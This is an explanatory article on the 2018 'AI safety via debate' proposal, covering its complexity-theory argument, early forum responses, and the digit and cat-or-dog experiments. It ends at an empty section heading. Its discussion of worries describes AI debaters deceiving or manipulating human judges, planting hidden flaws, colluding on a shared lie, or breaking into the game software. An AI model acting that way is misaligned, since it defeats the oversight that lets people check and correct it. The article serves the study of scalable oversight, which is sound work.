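# How the 2018 "AI safety via debate" proposal and its complexity-theory argument were received

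## What did the 2018 paper claim, and how did it qualify the claim?

Debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue over a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) made the proposal at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They supported it with an argument from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, and with a small experiment in which the judge was a classifier of handwritten digits. Debate is one of the earliest methods of what researchers now call scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided.

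A person can teach a system an easy task by demonstrating it. When a task is somewhat harder and the person cannot do it herself, she can still teach it by judging the system's attempts; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Neither method works when the person cannot tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, gives the example of an AI system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots, where a supervisor could watch every move and still not know whether the plan was good.

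One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws in the first system's answer. But an alleged flaw may be bogus and can be as hard to judge as the answer was, so it has to be checked for flaws too, and so does each objection after it. Irving and colleagues propose that the two systems keep objecting to one another until they reach a point small enough for a person to decide.

### The debate game

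Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (they may give the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge's instructions can be as simple as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. One neural network can play both sides, so the system can train against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. After training, the debates are no longer necessary. Users take the opening answer, and the hope is that a system which has learned to expect a capable critic will open with the truth.

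The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans back. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can see no further way to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because she might have forgotten about passports and felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, then felt sure of Alaska after Alice's reply.

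The debate leaves out much that a human adviser would mention, such as how the beaches compare or how warm Alaska is in summer. Alice also cannot switch her answer to Hawaii when the passport point fails. Under a rule called precommitment, each debater must state its answer before the argument begins, and Alice loses if she changes hers. With both answers fixed, the debate follows a single line of argument through what may be an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints.

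The judge can learn about the whole tree from one line because each debater picked the strongest move it could find at every turn. If the passport was the best objection to Bali and it failed, the weaker objections would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching two professionals play Go. The novice could not say which first move is best, since that depends on every possible continuation, but she can count the score at the end. The result of one game between strong players is evidence about the moves that led to it.

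All this depends on the paper's central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues offer this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that ordinary machine-learning methods can find something close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. These hopes do not follow logically from the central claim, and the paper does not present them as if they did.

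### From P to PSPACE

In their complexity argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, which reads a question and the debaters' statements and returns a one-bit verdict. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as their standard model of feasible computation. For a question of length n = 100, a running time of n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. The debaters may compute for as long as they like.

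When H answers alone, without a debate, the questions it can settle form the class P, which includes testing whether a given number is prime. Irving and colleagues liken this case to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples people have labelled and cannot go much beyond them.

Now let Alice make one statement, x, in support of a "yes", and let H check it. The answer is "yes" exactly when some statement passes the check, which a logician writes as

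∃x H(q, x) = 1

where q is the question and ∃ means "there exists". These questions form the class NP. Finding a clash-free timetable for a large school may be very hard, but anybody can check one that Alice hands over. The counterpart in machine learning is a single system whose finished work a person scores.

Next Bob gets a reply, y. Alice wins only if her x survives every reply that he could make:

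∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

where ∀ means "for all". The "for all" comes from Bob's skill. An optimal Bob finds a successful reply whenever there is one, so if his best reply fails, every reply fails. The holiday question fits here. Take all possible itineraries, of which there are far too many to list, and ask whether the best one includes Alaska. Alice names an itinerary with Alaska in it, Bob tries to name a better one, and H has only to compare two itineraries. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P.

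Each further turn adds one more quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. A debate with a fixed number of turns n can answer the questions in the class ΣₙP, and these classes together make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

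A computer can work out who wins a debate under optimal play by going through the tree of possible debates one path at a time. It erases each path from memory before starting the next and keeps only a running verdict at each fork of the current path. There are exponentially many paths, so this takes a very long time, but each path is short, so it takes little memory. Debate therefore cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorem 1 of the paper establishes the converse, that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, gives the right answer.

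The proof takes two sentences. A theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation shows that one can rewrite any question in PSPACE as a formula

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

with polynomially many quantifiers and a polynomial-time H, in such a way that the formula is true exactly when the answer is "yes". Let Alice choose the values under ∃, let Bob choose those under ∀, and let H be the judge; Alice then has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. The mathematical work all sits in the textbook theorem. What Irving and colleagues added was the reading, in which the quantifiers become turns taken by AI systems and H becomes a stand-in for the person who supervises them.

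The claim that debate lets a judge settle harder questions than plain checking does assumes that PSPACE is larger than NP, though this condition usually goes unstated. Complexity theorists overwhelmingly believe that it is larger, but nobody has proved it, or even proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

### Counting primes

The paper's best illustration is the problem of counting the primes below some large number. A judge can test any single number quickly but cannot test them all.

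In a small example of the game, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven. The true figures add up to six, so at least one of hers is false. Bob identifies a false one, Alice must split that half the same way, and they continue until a single number remains.

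| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks it, finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and awards the game to Bob. If Alice had said six at the start and split honestly, Bob would have had no false half to pick, and any choices he made would have led to a number Alice was right about.

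Sixteen numbers took four halvings. Numbers of up to 100 bits give about 10³⁰ candidates, which take 100 halvings. The judge does one addition per round and one primality test at the end. Alice's and Bob's moves correspond to alternating quantifiers. Alice's total is right if there is a split such that, for whichever half Bob picks, there is a further split, and so on down to H.

The judge has learned little, though, because she never checks the other half in any round. She takes Bob's silence about it as evidence, which is only as reliable as Bob's arithmetic. If he had picked the range 0–7 in the first round, where Alice's figure of four is correct, Alice could have split honestly from there and won with a false total. Bob needs the true counts to choose well, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among n-bit numbers takes about 2 to the power n/2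 steps, or roughly a million billion at 100 bits.

The same halving method works for simulations. If H can check one step of a physical process, Alice can state the process's final state after exponentially many steps and its state halfway through. Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until only one step is left for H to check. Games are even easier, because two debaters can argue over whether the first player wins at Go by playing Go.

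### Amplification

Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an older idea of Christiano's. In amplification, as in debate, a person faces a question she cannot answer, but she has help from AI assistants instead of a second system arguing against the first. She splits the question into subquestions, the assistants answer those, and she combines their answers. To count the primes in a range, she would ask one assistant about the lower half and another about the upper half, then add the two counts. The system then trains on her combined answer, so that in the next round each assistant can handle a question as large as her original one, and she can start with harder questions. The first version of the debate paper cites the work on amplification as still in review, and the revised version cites it by title, as *Supervising strong learners by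 amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei.

Debate and amplification correspond to two definitions of the complexity class PSPACE, one based on adversarial games of polynomial length and the other on recursion of polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory. In practice, the next question in amplification comes from the human or a model that has learned from human examples, while in debate it comes from the opponent. Relying on the opponent helps if there are too many possibly relevant subquestions for any person to pick the good ones. Debate can also be shallower. If the judge can compare pairs of destinations, two turns are enough to find the best holiday, while amplification needs something like a knockout tournament among all of them. Irving and colleagues add that this advantage disappears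 if one trains amplification's question-asker as an adversary too, which more or less merges the two methods.

### What Theorem 1 does and does not assume

Theorem 1 assumes optimal debaters. The judge needs only polynomial time, and in the prime-counting game it needs to do little more than add. People sometimes mistakenly describe the result as requiring an optimal judge.

Such a judge is weak, but unlike any person, it never makes a mistake. Theorem 1 also lets us choose a different judge for each problem, but we can't design a human judge to fit the problem. Irving and colleagues still take the theorem to indicate that, above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited practically only by the debaters' capacity, so the question becomes whether humans are above the threshold. This is partly justified, because one can translate every PSPACE question into a single kind of logical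 formula, and a judge who evaluates such formulas without mistakes is good enough for all of them. But nobody knows how to translate "Should we interview Eve?", one of the paper's own sample questions, into such a formula, and a threshold for flawless judges is little guide to how well debate works with judges who sometimes err.

The other common mistake is to attribute the theorem to IP = PSPACE, a famous result about interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier, and nobody argues the other side. The verifier asks random questions that the prover cannot predict, and it tolerates a small chance of error. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, showed that such verifiers can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. His proof turns a logical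 formula into a polynomial and has the verifier test the prover's claims about it at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim rarely passes the test.

Without random coin flips, an interactive proof can only decide problems in NP. A debate does not need them because Bob goes straight to the false half, so Theorem 1 has no probability of error. The two theorems therefore reach the same class, one through randomness and algebra and the other through alternating quantifiers. The first version of the debate paper, from May 2018, does not mention interactive proofs, and Irving and colleagues did not add a mention when they revised it.

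The distinction matters for more than credit because the judge is meant to be a person. The argument from quantifiers treats H as a black box that takes in statements and returns verdicts. Shamir's proof requires rewriting the formula as algebra, which nobody can do with human judgement.

### The authors' own doubts

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect any system that can be trained in practice to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that, at least in theory, human feedback need not be the bottleneck, and that the limits could instead be the models' capacity and our ability to train them. In their conclusion, they identify the formal model's main simplifications as judges who are limited but never err and debaters who have unlimited computing power. They treat whether debate works with human judges as an empirical question,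 and they describe debate in natural language as only a proposal.

The introduction to "AI safety via debate" is less guarded, stating that the PSPACE analogue corresponds to "aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". The next sentence warns that matters are subtler with real people and real machine learning, but readers can easily remember the first sentence and forget the second. OpenAI's post is more careful. It leaves out PSPACE and says that self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

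Irving and colleagues then devote a section to ten reasons to worry, several of which concern the judge. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be impossible to defeat. Irving and colleagues suggest panels of judges, better instructions and practice as possible remedies. People may also fail to follow the debate. In one example, a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied, comes down to one inference among terms she does not understand. Irving and colleagues ask whether she could check it, and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw the other debater fails to point out. They expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they do not answer the questions. If the judge cannot decide, they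 would like the debaters to be able to say so and to win by defending their ignorance, because they think honest ignorance is fine while a successful lie could be disastrous.

Even an unbiased judge may not be sophisticated enough. Real conclusions often depend on weighing many considerations together, but a debate follows only one. Alice can state her overall weighing and let Bob attack any part of it. This works perfectly when the parts combine by addition, as the primes do, but may not otherwise. Some arguments need concepts that the judge lacks and that no one can reduce to mechanical rules. A sufficiently capable system might also manipulate the judge outright or break into the software that runs the game. Training a superhuman system to be convincing also sounds uncomfortably like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues reply that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters when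 both seem honest, would make things worse because the two could then agree on a shared lie.

Other worries concern training. Debaters might learn to be honest, then lose the ability to catch lies through lack of practice, so that one of them could win for a while by lying again. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules out such cycles. A debate might also fail to settle, with each new statement changing the judge's mind right up to the end, though researchers can measure this by asking the judge for her opinion during the debate.

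The remaining worries concern the assumption of unlimited computing power. Arguing well for an answer may take a larger model than knowing the answer, in which case systems trained by debate would be weaker than their unsafe competitors. No practical system plays optimally, either, so it matters how debaters behave when they are only close to optimal. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and they admit that this hope "is far from a solid argument". They add, in a later section on variants of the game, that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute, though self-play keeps the two evenly matched.

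The most technical worry is that the halving trick for simulations fails when each step involves randomness. A dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that any realistic system could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process is chaotic. They left the search for a natural protocol open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) took up that problem, along with the 2018 assumption that the honest side can simulate exponentially many steps.

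## How did the first readers respond?

The first public discussion of the paper took place on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people working on AI alignment. The user ESRogs posted a link to the paper on 5 May 2018, two days after OpenAI announced the proposal. The response was modest. The archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, shows 27 points from readers' votes and 14 comments for the link, while a technical question that Christiano posted later the same day, on a different subject, has 70 comments. But at least two of the paper's three authors replied, and in places they expressed more doubt than they had in the paper.

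### How long must a debate be?

The first comment, apparently by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote regularly on the forum, was also the most thorough. Dai called the idea creative. He especially liked the complexity analogies, the number of reasons to worry that the paper covered, and its explanation of how debate relates to amplification. He expected debate to be about as hard to get working as amplification, for many of the same reasons.

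In the formal model, Alice and Bob may send statements whose length grows polynomially with the length of the question. Dai argued that the analogy he had just praised applies to a real debate only if statements can grow polynomially with the combined length of the question and answer. If statements are kept short for security, since a long one gives a debater more room to manipulate the judge, the number of rounds has to grow instead. This hardly matters for "Alaska or Bali?", but Dai had in mind requests to write a novel, write a program, or help a user in light of everything known about them. A novel of 100,000 words has roughly 600,000 characters, so even one round per thousand characters would mean 600 rounds.

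The analogy still fails if both the length of the statements and the number of rounds are capped. A fixed number of statements, each of a fixed length, allows only a fixed number of possible debates, and a computer could run the judge H on all of them in polynomial time. Debate could then settle only questions in P, which H can settle alone. The number of possible debates may be astronomically large, so a short debate could still help a real judge a great deal, but the PSPACE result would no longer be a reason to expect that it does.

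Dai also thought that keeping debates short for practical reasons would favour answers with short defences. Suppose the question asks for a piece of software. Showing that a program is good may require explaining its architecture, which takes time. If the debate is too short for that, the debaters will compete on qualities that are quick to argue about, such as size and speed, and the judge will get a program she probably didn't want.

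Irving had no account on the forum, so somebody else posted his reply. He agreed with the point about security. He also accepted that there was a bias towards short debates, but said it could also be called a bias towards answers we can be confident in, and that it was too early to know which description was more accurate. He thought the important question was whether the bias produces misleading answers or only less precise ones, including "I don't know". His reply is fair for factual questions where an honest "I don't know" does no harm, but it is less convincing for Dai's software example, where the user gets a definite answer that the debaters have optimised for the wrong thing.

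### What would a real debate look like?

Dai wanted examples of how the authors expected debates in ordinary language to go. He assumed that the holiday debate was not meant to be realistic, since Alice would be unlikely to bring up the passport if she knew that Bob had a strong counterargument, but he worried that readers would base their intuitions on it. He also pointed out that if honesty is the better strategy, as the authors hope, both debaters should usually give the same answer. He asked what they would then argue about, and how the rule against switching would affect a debater who honestly changed its mind after further thought.

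Irving admitted that he too was dissatisfied with existing accounts of what near-optimal debates look like. He suggested thinking through very short ones, of two to four steps, with more realistic counterarguments than those in the passport example. He thought any progress would be directly useful, because an understanding of good debates could go into the judge's instructions. On ties, he said that the rest of the game makes no difference once both debaters have given the same true answer. He was more concerned with what happens close to that point, and whether debaters might be drawn to agree on an answer that is slightly wrong.

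Dai also objected that debate puts answers supported by many small pieces of evidence at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice's case rests on twenty estimates and she has time to spend an hour on each. If she is honest and well calibrated, about as many of her estimates will be overconfident as underconfident. Bob can ignore ten of them, spend two hours on each of the others, and attack the most overconfident one he finds. He can do this whether or not her overall answer is right. Alice might defend herself by showing that she reasoned as well as anyone could have in the time, but the judge would then need a standard for good reasoning under limited resources. Dai pointed out that amplification had run into much the same problem.

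Another author, evidently Christiano, replied that he was relatively optimistic about fixing this. He suggested training a model to predict how a debate on each subquestion would come out, so that the verdict would not depend on the single point Bob chose to attack. He conceded more on manipulation. Dai had objected that Bob can protect a judge from Alice's tricks only if he spots the same weakness in the judge, recognises that Alice is exploiting it, and persuades the judge of this before the trick has worked. Christiano wrote that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". He thought restricting debaters to short sentences helped but didn't fix the problem. When a commenter asked whether the paper was therefore more optimistic than he was, he said the paper's language was a compromise, though not far from his own view.

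### What does debate add to amplification?

Dai had asked how debate and amplification were likely to compare in practice, and Irving thought it was too early to say. The clearest difference he could offer, which the paper also gives, was that debates can be shallower. He said the intuition is that a human may struggle to think of the subquestion that exposes a flaw, and in debate she doesn't have to. Amplification, on the other hand, looks less adversarial because its simplest form uses only supervised learning. Neither Irving nor Christiano wanted to rely on that point, because an argument that depends on the learning method can't show that the training goal itself has no dangerous solutions.

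Christiano expected that amplification would need reinforcement learning in the long run, in which a system learns from rewards and not only from examples. He reasoned that copying an expert exactly is usually much harder than doing the expert's task, and that an approximate copy may lose whatever made the original good. For example, a robot that roughly imitates the movements of picking up a glass may fail to pick it up. Amplification with reinforcement learning is already very close to debate, because the system samples two answers to a question and a human decides which is better, asking the system subquestions to help her decide.

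Christiano thought the most important difference between amplification and debate was the purpose of the subanswers. In amplification, the system answers each subquestion as though it were the main question and would be rewarded for that answer. In debate, each debater gives subanswers to support its original answer, so it has a motive to find the weakest point in its opponent's case. Christiano regarded this way of choosing which subquestions to train on as debate's main advantage. He added that it had been his main argument for debate in 2015, three years before the paper.

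The prime-counting game shows how much it could matter that an opponent chooses which branch to examine. For numbers of up to 100 bits, a single false count may be at the end of only one branch in about 10³⁰. A training process that samples branches at random will almost certainly never reach it, while an opponent who knows where the error is, and wins by exposing it, will choose that branch. This is a more practical argument for debate than the PSPACE result because it would hold even if debate and amplification could solve exactly the same class of problems, but it requires an opponent who can find the error.

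### The costly computation

Dai asked whether a company could use this kind of debate to choose between two suppliers, and if so, why nobody did. Irving answered that people use adversarial debate quite often, but under poor rules. Lawyers write the rules for legal debates, and tenured professors write the rules for academic ones. He was optimistic about designing better ones. Christiano agreed that much better debates among people were probably possible, but thought achieving them would be hard and bring only modest gains.

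Another commenter pointed to an obstacle that better rules would not remove. Suppliers have private information. If one makes a false claim about what its product is made of, the other can't refute it, because it has never seen inside its rival's factory. Two AI systems presumably have the same public information, but the commenter observed that computation can create new private information. If the debaters have a long time to prepare, Alice can run a large computation that Bob hasn't run and can't repeat during the debate, and then lie about the result.

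This does not contradict Theorem 1, where Bob has unlimited computing power and can repeat anything Alice has done. It applies once the debaters' computing power is limited. Giving them equal computing power doesn't help much, because Alice chooses how to use hers and Bob has to guess.

Christiano mentioned one possible defence against subtle flaws in an argument when he listed how machine debaters differ from human ones. The debaters might share activations, the internal values that a neural network computes on its way to an output, so that each could tell when the other had planted such a flaw. But a debater that knows a claim is false may still be unable to show a judge why, and this problem returned in a harder form when researchers ran debates between people. Christiano also gave less weight than the paper did to having one model play both sides. He wrote that the model's ability will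 differ between the two sides of an argument, so he did not consider self-play a large advantage.

### Vaniver, Worley and Shah

Irving and colleagues released a web version of a game along with the paper. In the game, two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The LessWrong user Vaniver, who had read an early draft of the paper, played it several times and posted his impressions on 9 May. His post earned 35 points by GreaterWrong's count, more than the original link.

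Vaniver found that the players communicated mostly by drawing boxes around the animal's features, and that a single pixel could seldom settle their disagreements. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but a single pale pixel might be a whisker or light on dark fur. In one game he gained an advantage by knowing that dogs can't have tortoiseshell coats. A judge who did not know this would have had to take his word, and he could have stated an invented rule just as confidently.

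He then asked what would happen if the debate were about a drug instead of a photograph, with one system arguing that the drug lengthens life and the other that it shortens it. They may agree about every measurement and disagree only about what the measurements imply. Then no small checkable fact decides the debate unless the judge knows the subject about as well as the debaters do. Vaniver also described a game at his office over an ambiguous drawing, in which one player sincerely saw a cat and the other a dog. Debate is meant to catch liars, and it isn't obvious what it does when both sides are sincere. A commenter replied that the debaters should give probabilities and argue for those, but agreed that a judge needs enough expertise to assess a disputed inference, and was not sure what to do when the honest side cannot teach her that expertise.

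Vaniver nevertheless became more optimistic about debate after playing the game. Honest players could speak quickly, while a liar had to check each lie against everything the opponent might reveal. He expected debate to be a small part of alignment. He thought training AI systems to persuade people was dangerous, but that the adversarial set-up made it somewhat safer.

Gordon Worley, who posted a section-by-section commentary a few hours later, was more sceptical. He had already been thinking about a similar idea and had concluded that debate wouldn't work. He preferred what he called dialectic, in which a single system argues for a thesis, then against it, and then forms a synthesis that the evidence supports better than either. He objected mainly to precommitment. He argued that when Alice sees too late that she should have said Hawaii, both debaters have really lost, because one of them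 has found a better answer and cannot give it.

Worley thought that debate would therefore have to be part of a larger process that lets the debaters change. The training proposed in the paper is such a process, since an Alice who loses with Alaska has a reason to open with Hawaii next time. His objection has more force against a single debate or a system that has stopped learning. He made a stronger point when he said he could find no compelling argument that the judge would reliably punish lies, which the paper's central claim requires.

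One early reader skipped the experiments, which he considered mostly irrelevant to his interests, and did not comment on PSPACE. He was impressed by the paper's list of worries and noted that several hadn't occurred to him. He finished the paper less confident in debate but, to his surprise, a little more confident in amplification.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a weekly digest of alignment research. He covered the paper in his fifth issue, on 7 May, and returned to it a week later in *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018), where he made Vaniver's post his only highlight and listed Worley's without comment. He reported that Vaniver had become more optimistic but still worried that debate succeeds on toy examples because they are toys. Shah himself had at first found it quite unintuitive that a debate picks out one path through a tree of arguments, the step on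 which the whole complexity argument depends. He thought that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped. Dai, who had enjoyed the mathematics, had also asked for examples.

### Beyond the forum

On 9 May, the day of Vaniver's post, Beth Barnes presented Irving and colleagues' proposal at the University of Cambridge's engineering department, in the Engineering Safe AI seminar series. In her abstract, she explained debate as a way of using AI to help people supervise AI, and compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. She included no complexity theory, but asked people to bring laptops so that they could play the cat-or-dog game. Barnes later worked on debate herself, and was a researcher at OpenAI when AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed her about it.

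The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also gave the proposal one line in its *June 2018 Newsletter*. The item directly above it is Jessica Taylor's discussion of decision theory, game theory, NP and PSPACE, but nothing in the newsletter connects the two.

In an interview with Lucas Perry, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), released on 6 March 2019, Irving divided the problem of learning what humans want into three parts. The first is the machine learning, such as how to learn from few examples or poor data. The second is the human side, which covers how people respond to questions and how best to ask them. The third is making the system work when it is stronger than the people who supervise it. Irving placed debate in the third part and described it as a version of amplification.

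By then Irving had also turned to the human side. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which he wrote with the philosopher Amanda Askell, appeared in the online journal Distill on 19 February 2019. Irving and Askell start from the idea of teaching AI systems human values by asking people many questions and training a model on the answers. They define values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, after correction by reflection and allowing for differences between groups. The training can only be as good as the answers, and how well people answer is a question for psychology as much as for computer science.

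Irving and Askell called for experiments without machine learning, in which two people would take the place of the AI systems and debate before a human judge. Researchers could then study debate in ordinary language without waiting for AI systems that could do it. Irving and Askell wanted to know how good people are at judging debates, whether some are reliably better than others, whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another, and whether training improves that skill.

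In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already written that they hoped to learn a great deal from debates between humans in fields where the debaters have more time, information or expertise than the judge. The remark appeared in their section on worries, near the end of a discussion of what the complexity analogy might fail to cover. Nine months later, Irving and Askell turned the idea into a research programme and asked social scientists to join. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues traced the debate experiments that they and Irving ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 to both the original paper and this call for research on the human side.

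## What did the MNIST experiment show, and who built on it?

The only measured result in the 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" came from a game without human players, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. According to the abstract, debate raised a weak classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment was much smaller than the debates OpenAI ran between people in 2019.

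### The digit game

Two debaters see an image of a digit, drawn in white strokes on black, that is hidden from the judge. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has four pixels, or six in the longer version. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, which belong to the strokes.

The judge is a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it in advance to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen stroke pixels, then left it unchanged. Given random pixels, it identifies the correct digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six, compared with about 10% for guessing.

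The debaters had no training. They chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that plays out many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Before revealing each pixel, the program simulated 10,000 ways the debate could continue and used the judge to score the pixels at the end of each.

In one game that Irving and colleagues describe in OpenAI's post, the image is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no stroke, and the judge decides that it is a 5.

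The honest debater won this often:

| Pixels | First to move | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The abstract's figures are averages with precommitment. With six pixels, the judge's errors fell from about two images in five to one in nine. Without precommitment, the gain was much smaller, and it almost disappeared when the honest debater moved first with four pixels (51.0% accuracy, against 48.2% for random pixels).

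Precommitment matters so much because it lets the honest debater deal with one lie at a time. The liar names a false digit at the start, and the judge only compares its scores for that digit and the true one. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. The honest debater still has to beat every lie, but it can choose different pixels each time. If the image is a 5, it can answer "6" with pixels from the top right of the digit and "3" with pixels from the upper left. Without precommitment, the liar wins if the judge scores any false digit above the true one. The honest debater's two or three pixels then have to rule out all nine false digits together, and the liar can wait to see which digits those pixels fail to rule out.

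Irving and colleagues connect this to their argument that fixed answers allow short debates, and the experiment supports that argument quite directly.

Moving second also helps. If the first player has a winning plan, the second player can copy it by ignoring the opponent's previous move each time, or react to that move when that is better. Without precommitment, moving second gave the honest debater an advantage of 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With precommitment, the advantage was only about three points.

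Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had no such pattern. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause is the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, which the rule kept the honest debater from revealing. It could reveal only pixels from the 5's strokes, and nearly all of these would also fit an 8. Debate might have given a better result without this rule.

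### What the numbers support

The experimenters assigned the honest and lying roles in advance. They reasoned that if the honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and a system trained to optimal play would become honest. The honest debater usually won in this one small game, but nobody trained a debater, so the experiment doesn't show that training would find the honest strategy. Irving and colleagues say that their search, which ran on the test images with full access to the judge, models the limit in which debaters make no errors of generalisation.

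They also wanted to study debaters that reason better than the judge, but existing systems were mostly weaker than people. They instead used debaters that could see something the judge couldn't, and acknowledged that this replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". A judge who lacks pixels can settle the matter by looking at one, but a judge who cannot follow an argument may not understand it even after seeing every line.

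They say they kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would require knowing the true answers during the game, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows them. In the post they call the experiments "quite preliminary" and hope that people, or models trained on people's judgements, will eventually replace the classifier.

The experiment's most important limit for the paper's central claim is that debaters cannot lie about pixels. Irving and colleagues say debate needs this condition to work at all when the question is too large to show the judge, because debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. But it means that the liar's only false statement is its opening claim, and every later move is a true fact selected to mislead. The result is therefore evidence that an honest debater can often counter selective evidence with better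 evidence. It is much weaker evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since neither debater ever has to refute a false argument.

The digit game, which ends after at most six moves, also cannot test the PSPACE result.

### Cats and dogs

The cat-or-dog game that Vaniver tried comes closer to testing the central claim, because its debaters can make false claims. They talk to the judge in ordinary language, and only the single pixel each may reveal is guaranteed to be genuine. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, since two people who chose their own sides might both be honest.

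Although each debater can reveal only one pixel, Alice can establish many facts without revealing hers. Suppose she says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows that this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win, so if he doesn't, he effectively admits that she is right.

In the paper's example, the animal is a cat and Bob has to claim it is a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't accept that, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the picture, until he has to dispute a pixel that Alice can reveal.

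Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players knew what they were doing. The honest player usually won. In OpenAI's post, they add that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, who had the harder job. Vaniver also found the liar's job harder. They published no win rates and left formal tests for later. The result is encouraging, but a capable AI system might find it easier than people do to invent consistent lies quickly. Irving and colleagues also point out that someone could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

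*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes a later game in which two AI models argue over a question about an image that the judge cannot see. Each model must defend an assigned answer using details such as position, colour and size. The judge has only their arguments to rely on and, unlike the judge in the MNIST experiment, is shown no pixels guaranteed to come from the image.

### Rebuilding the experiment

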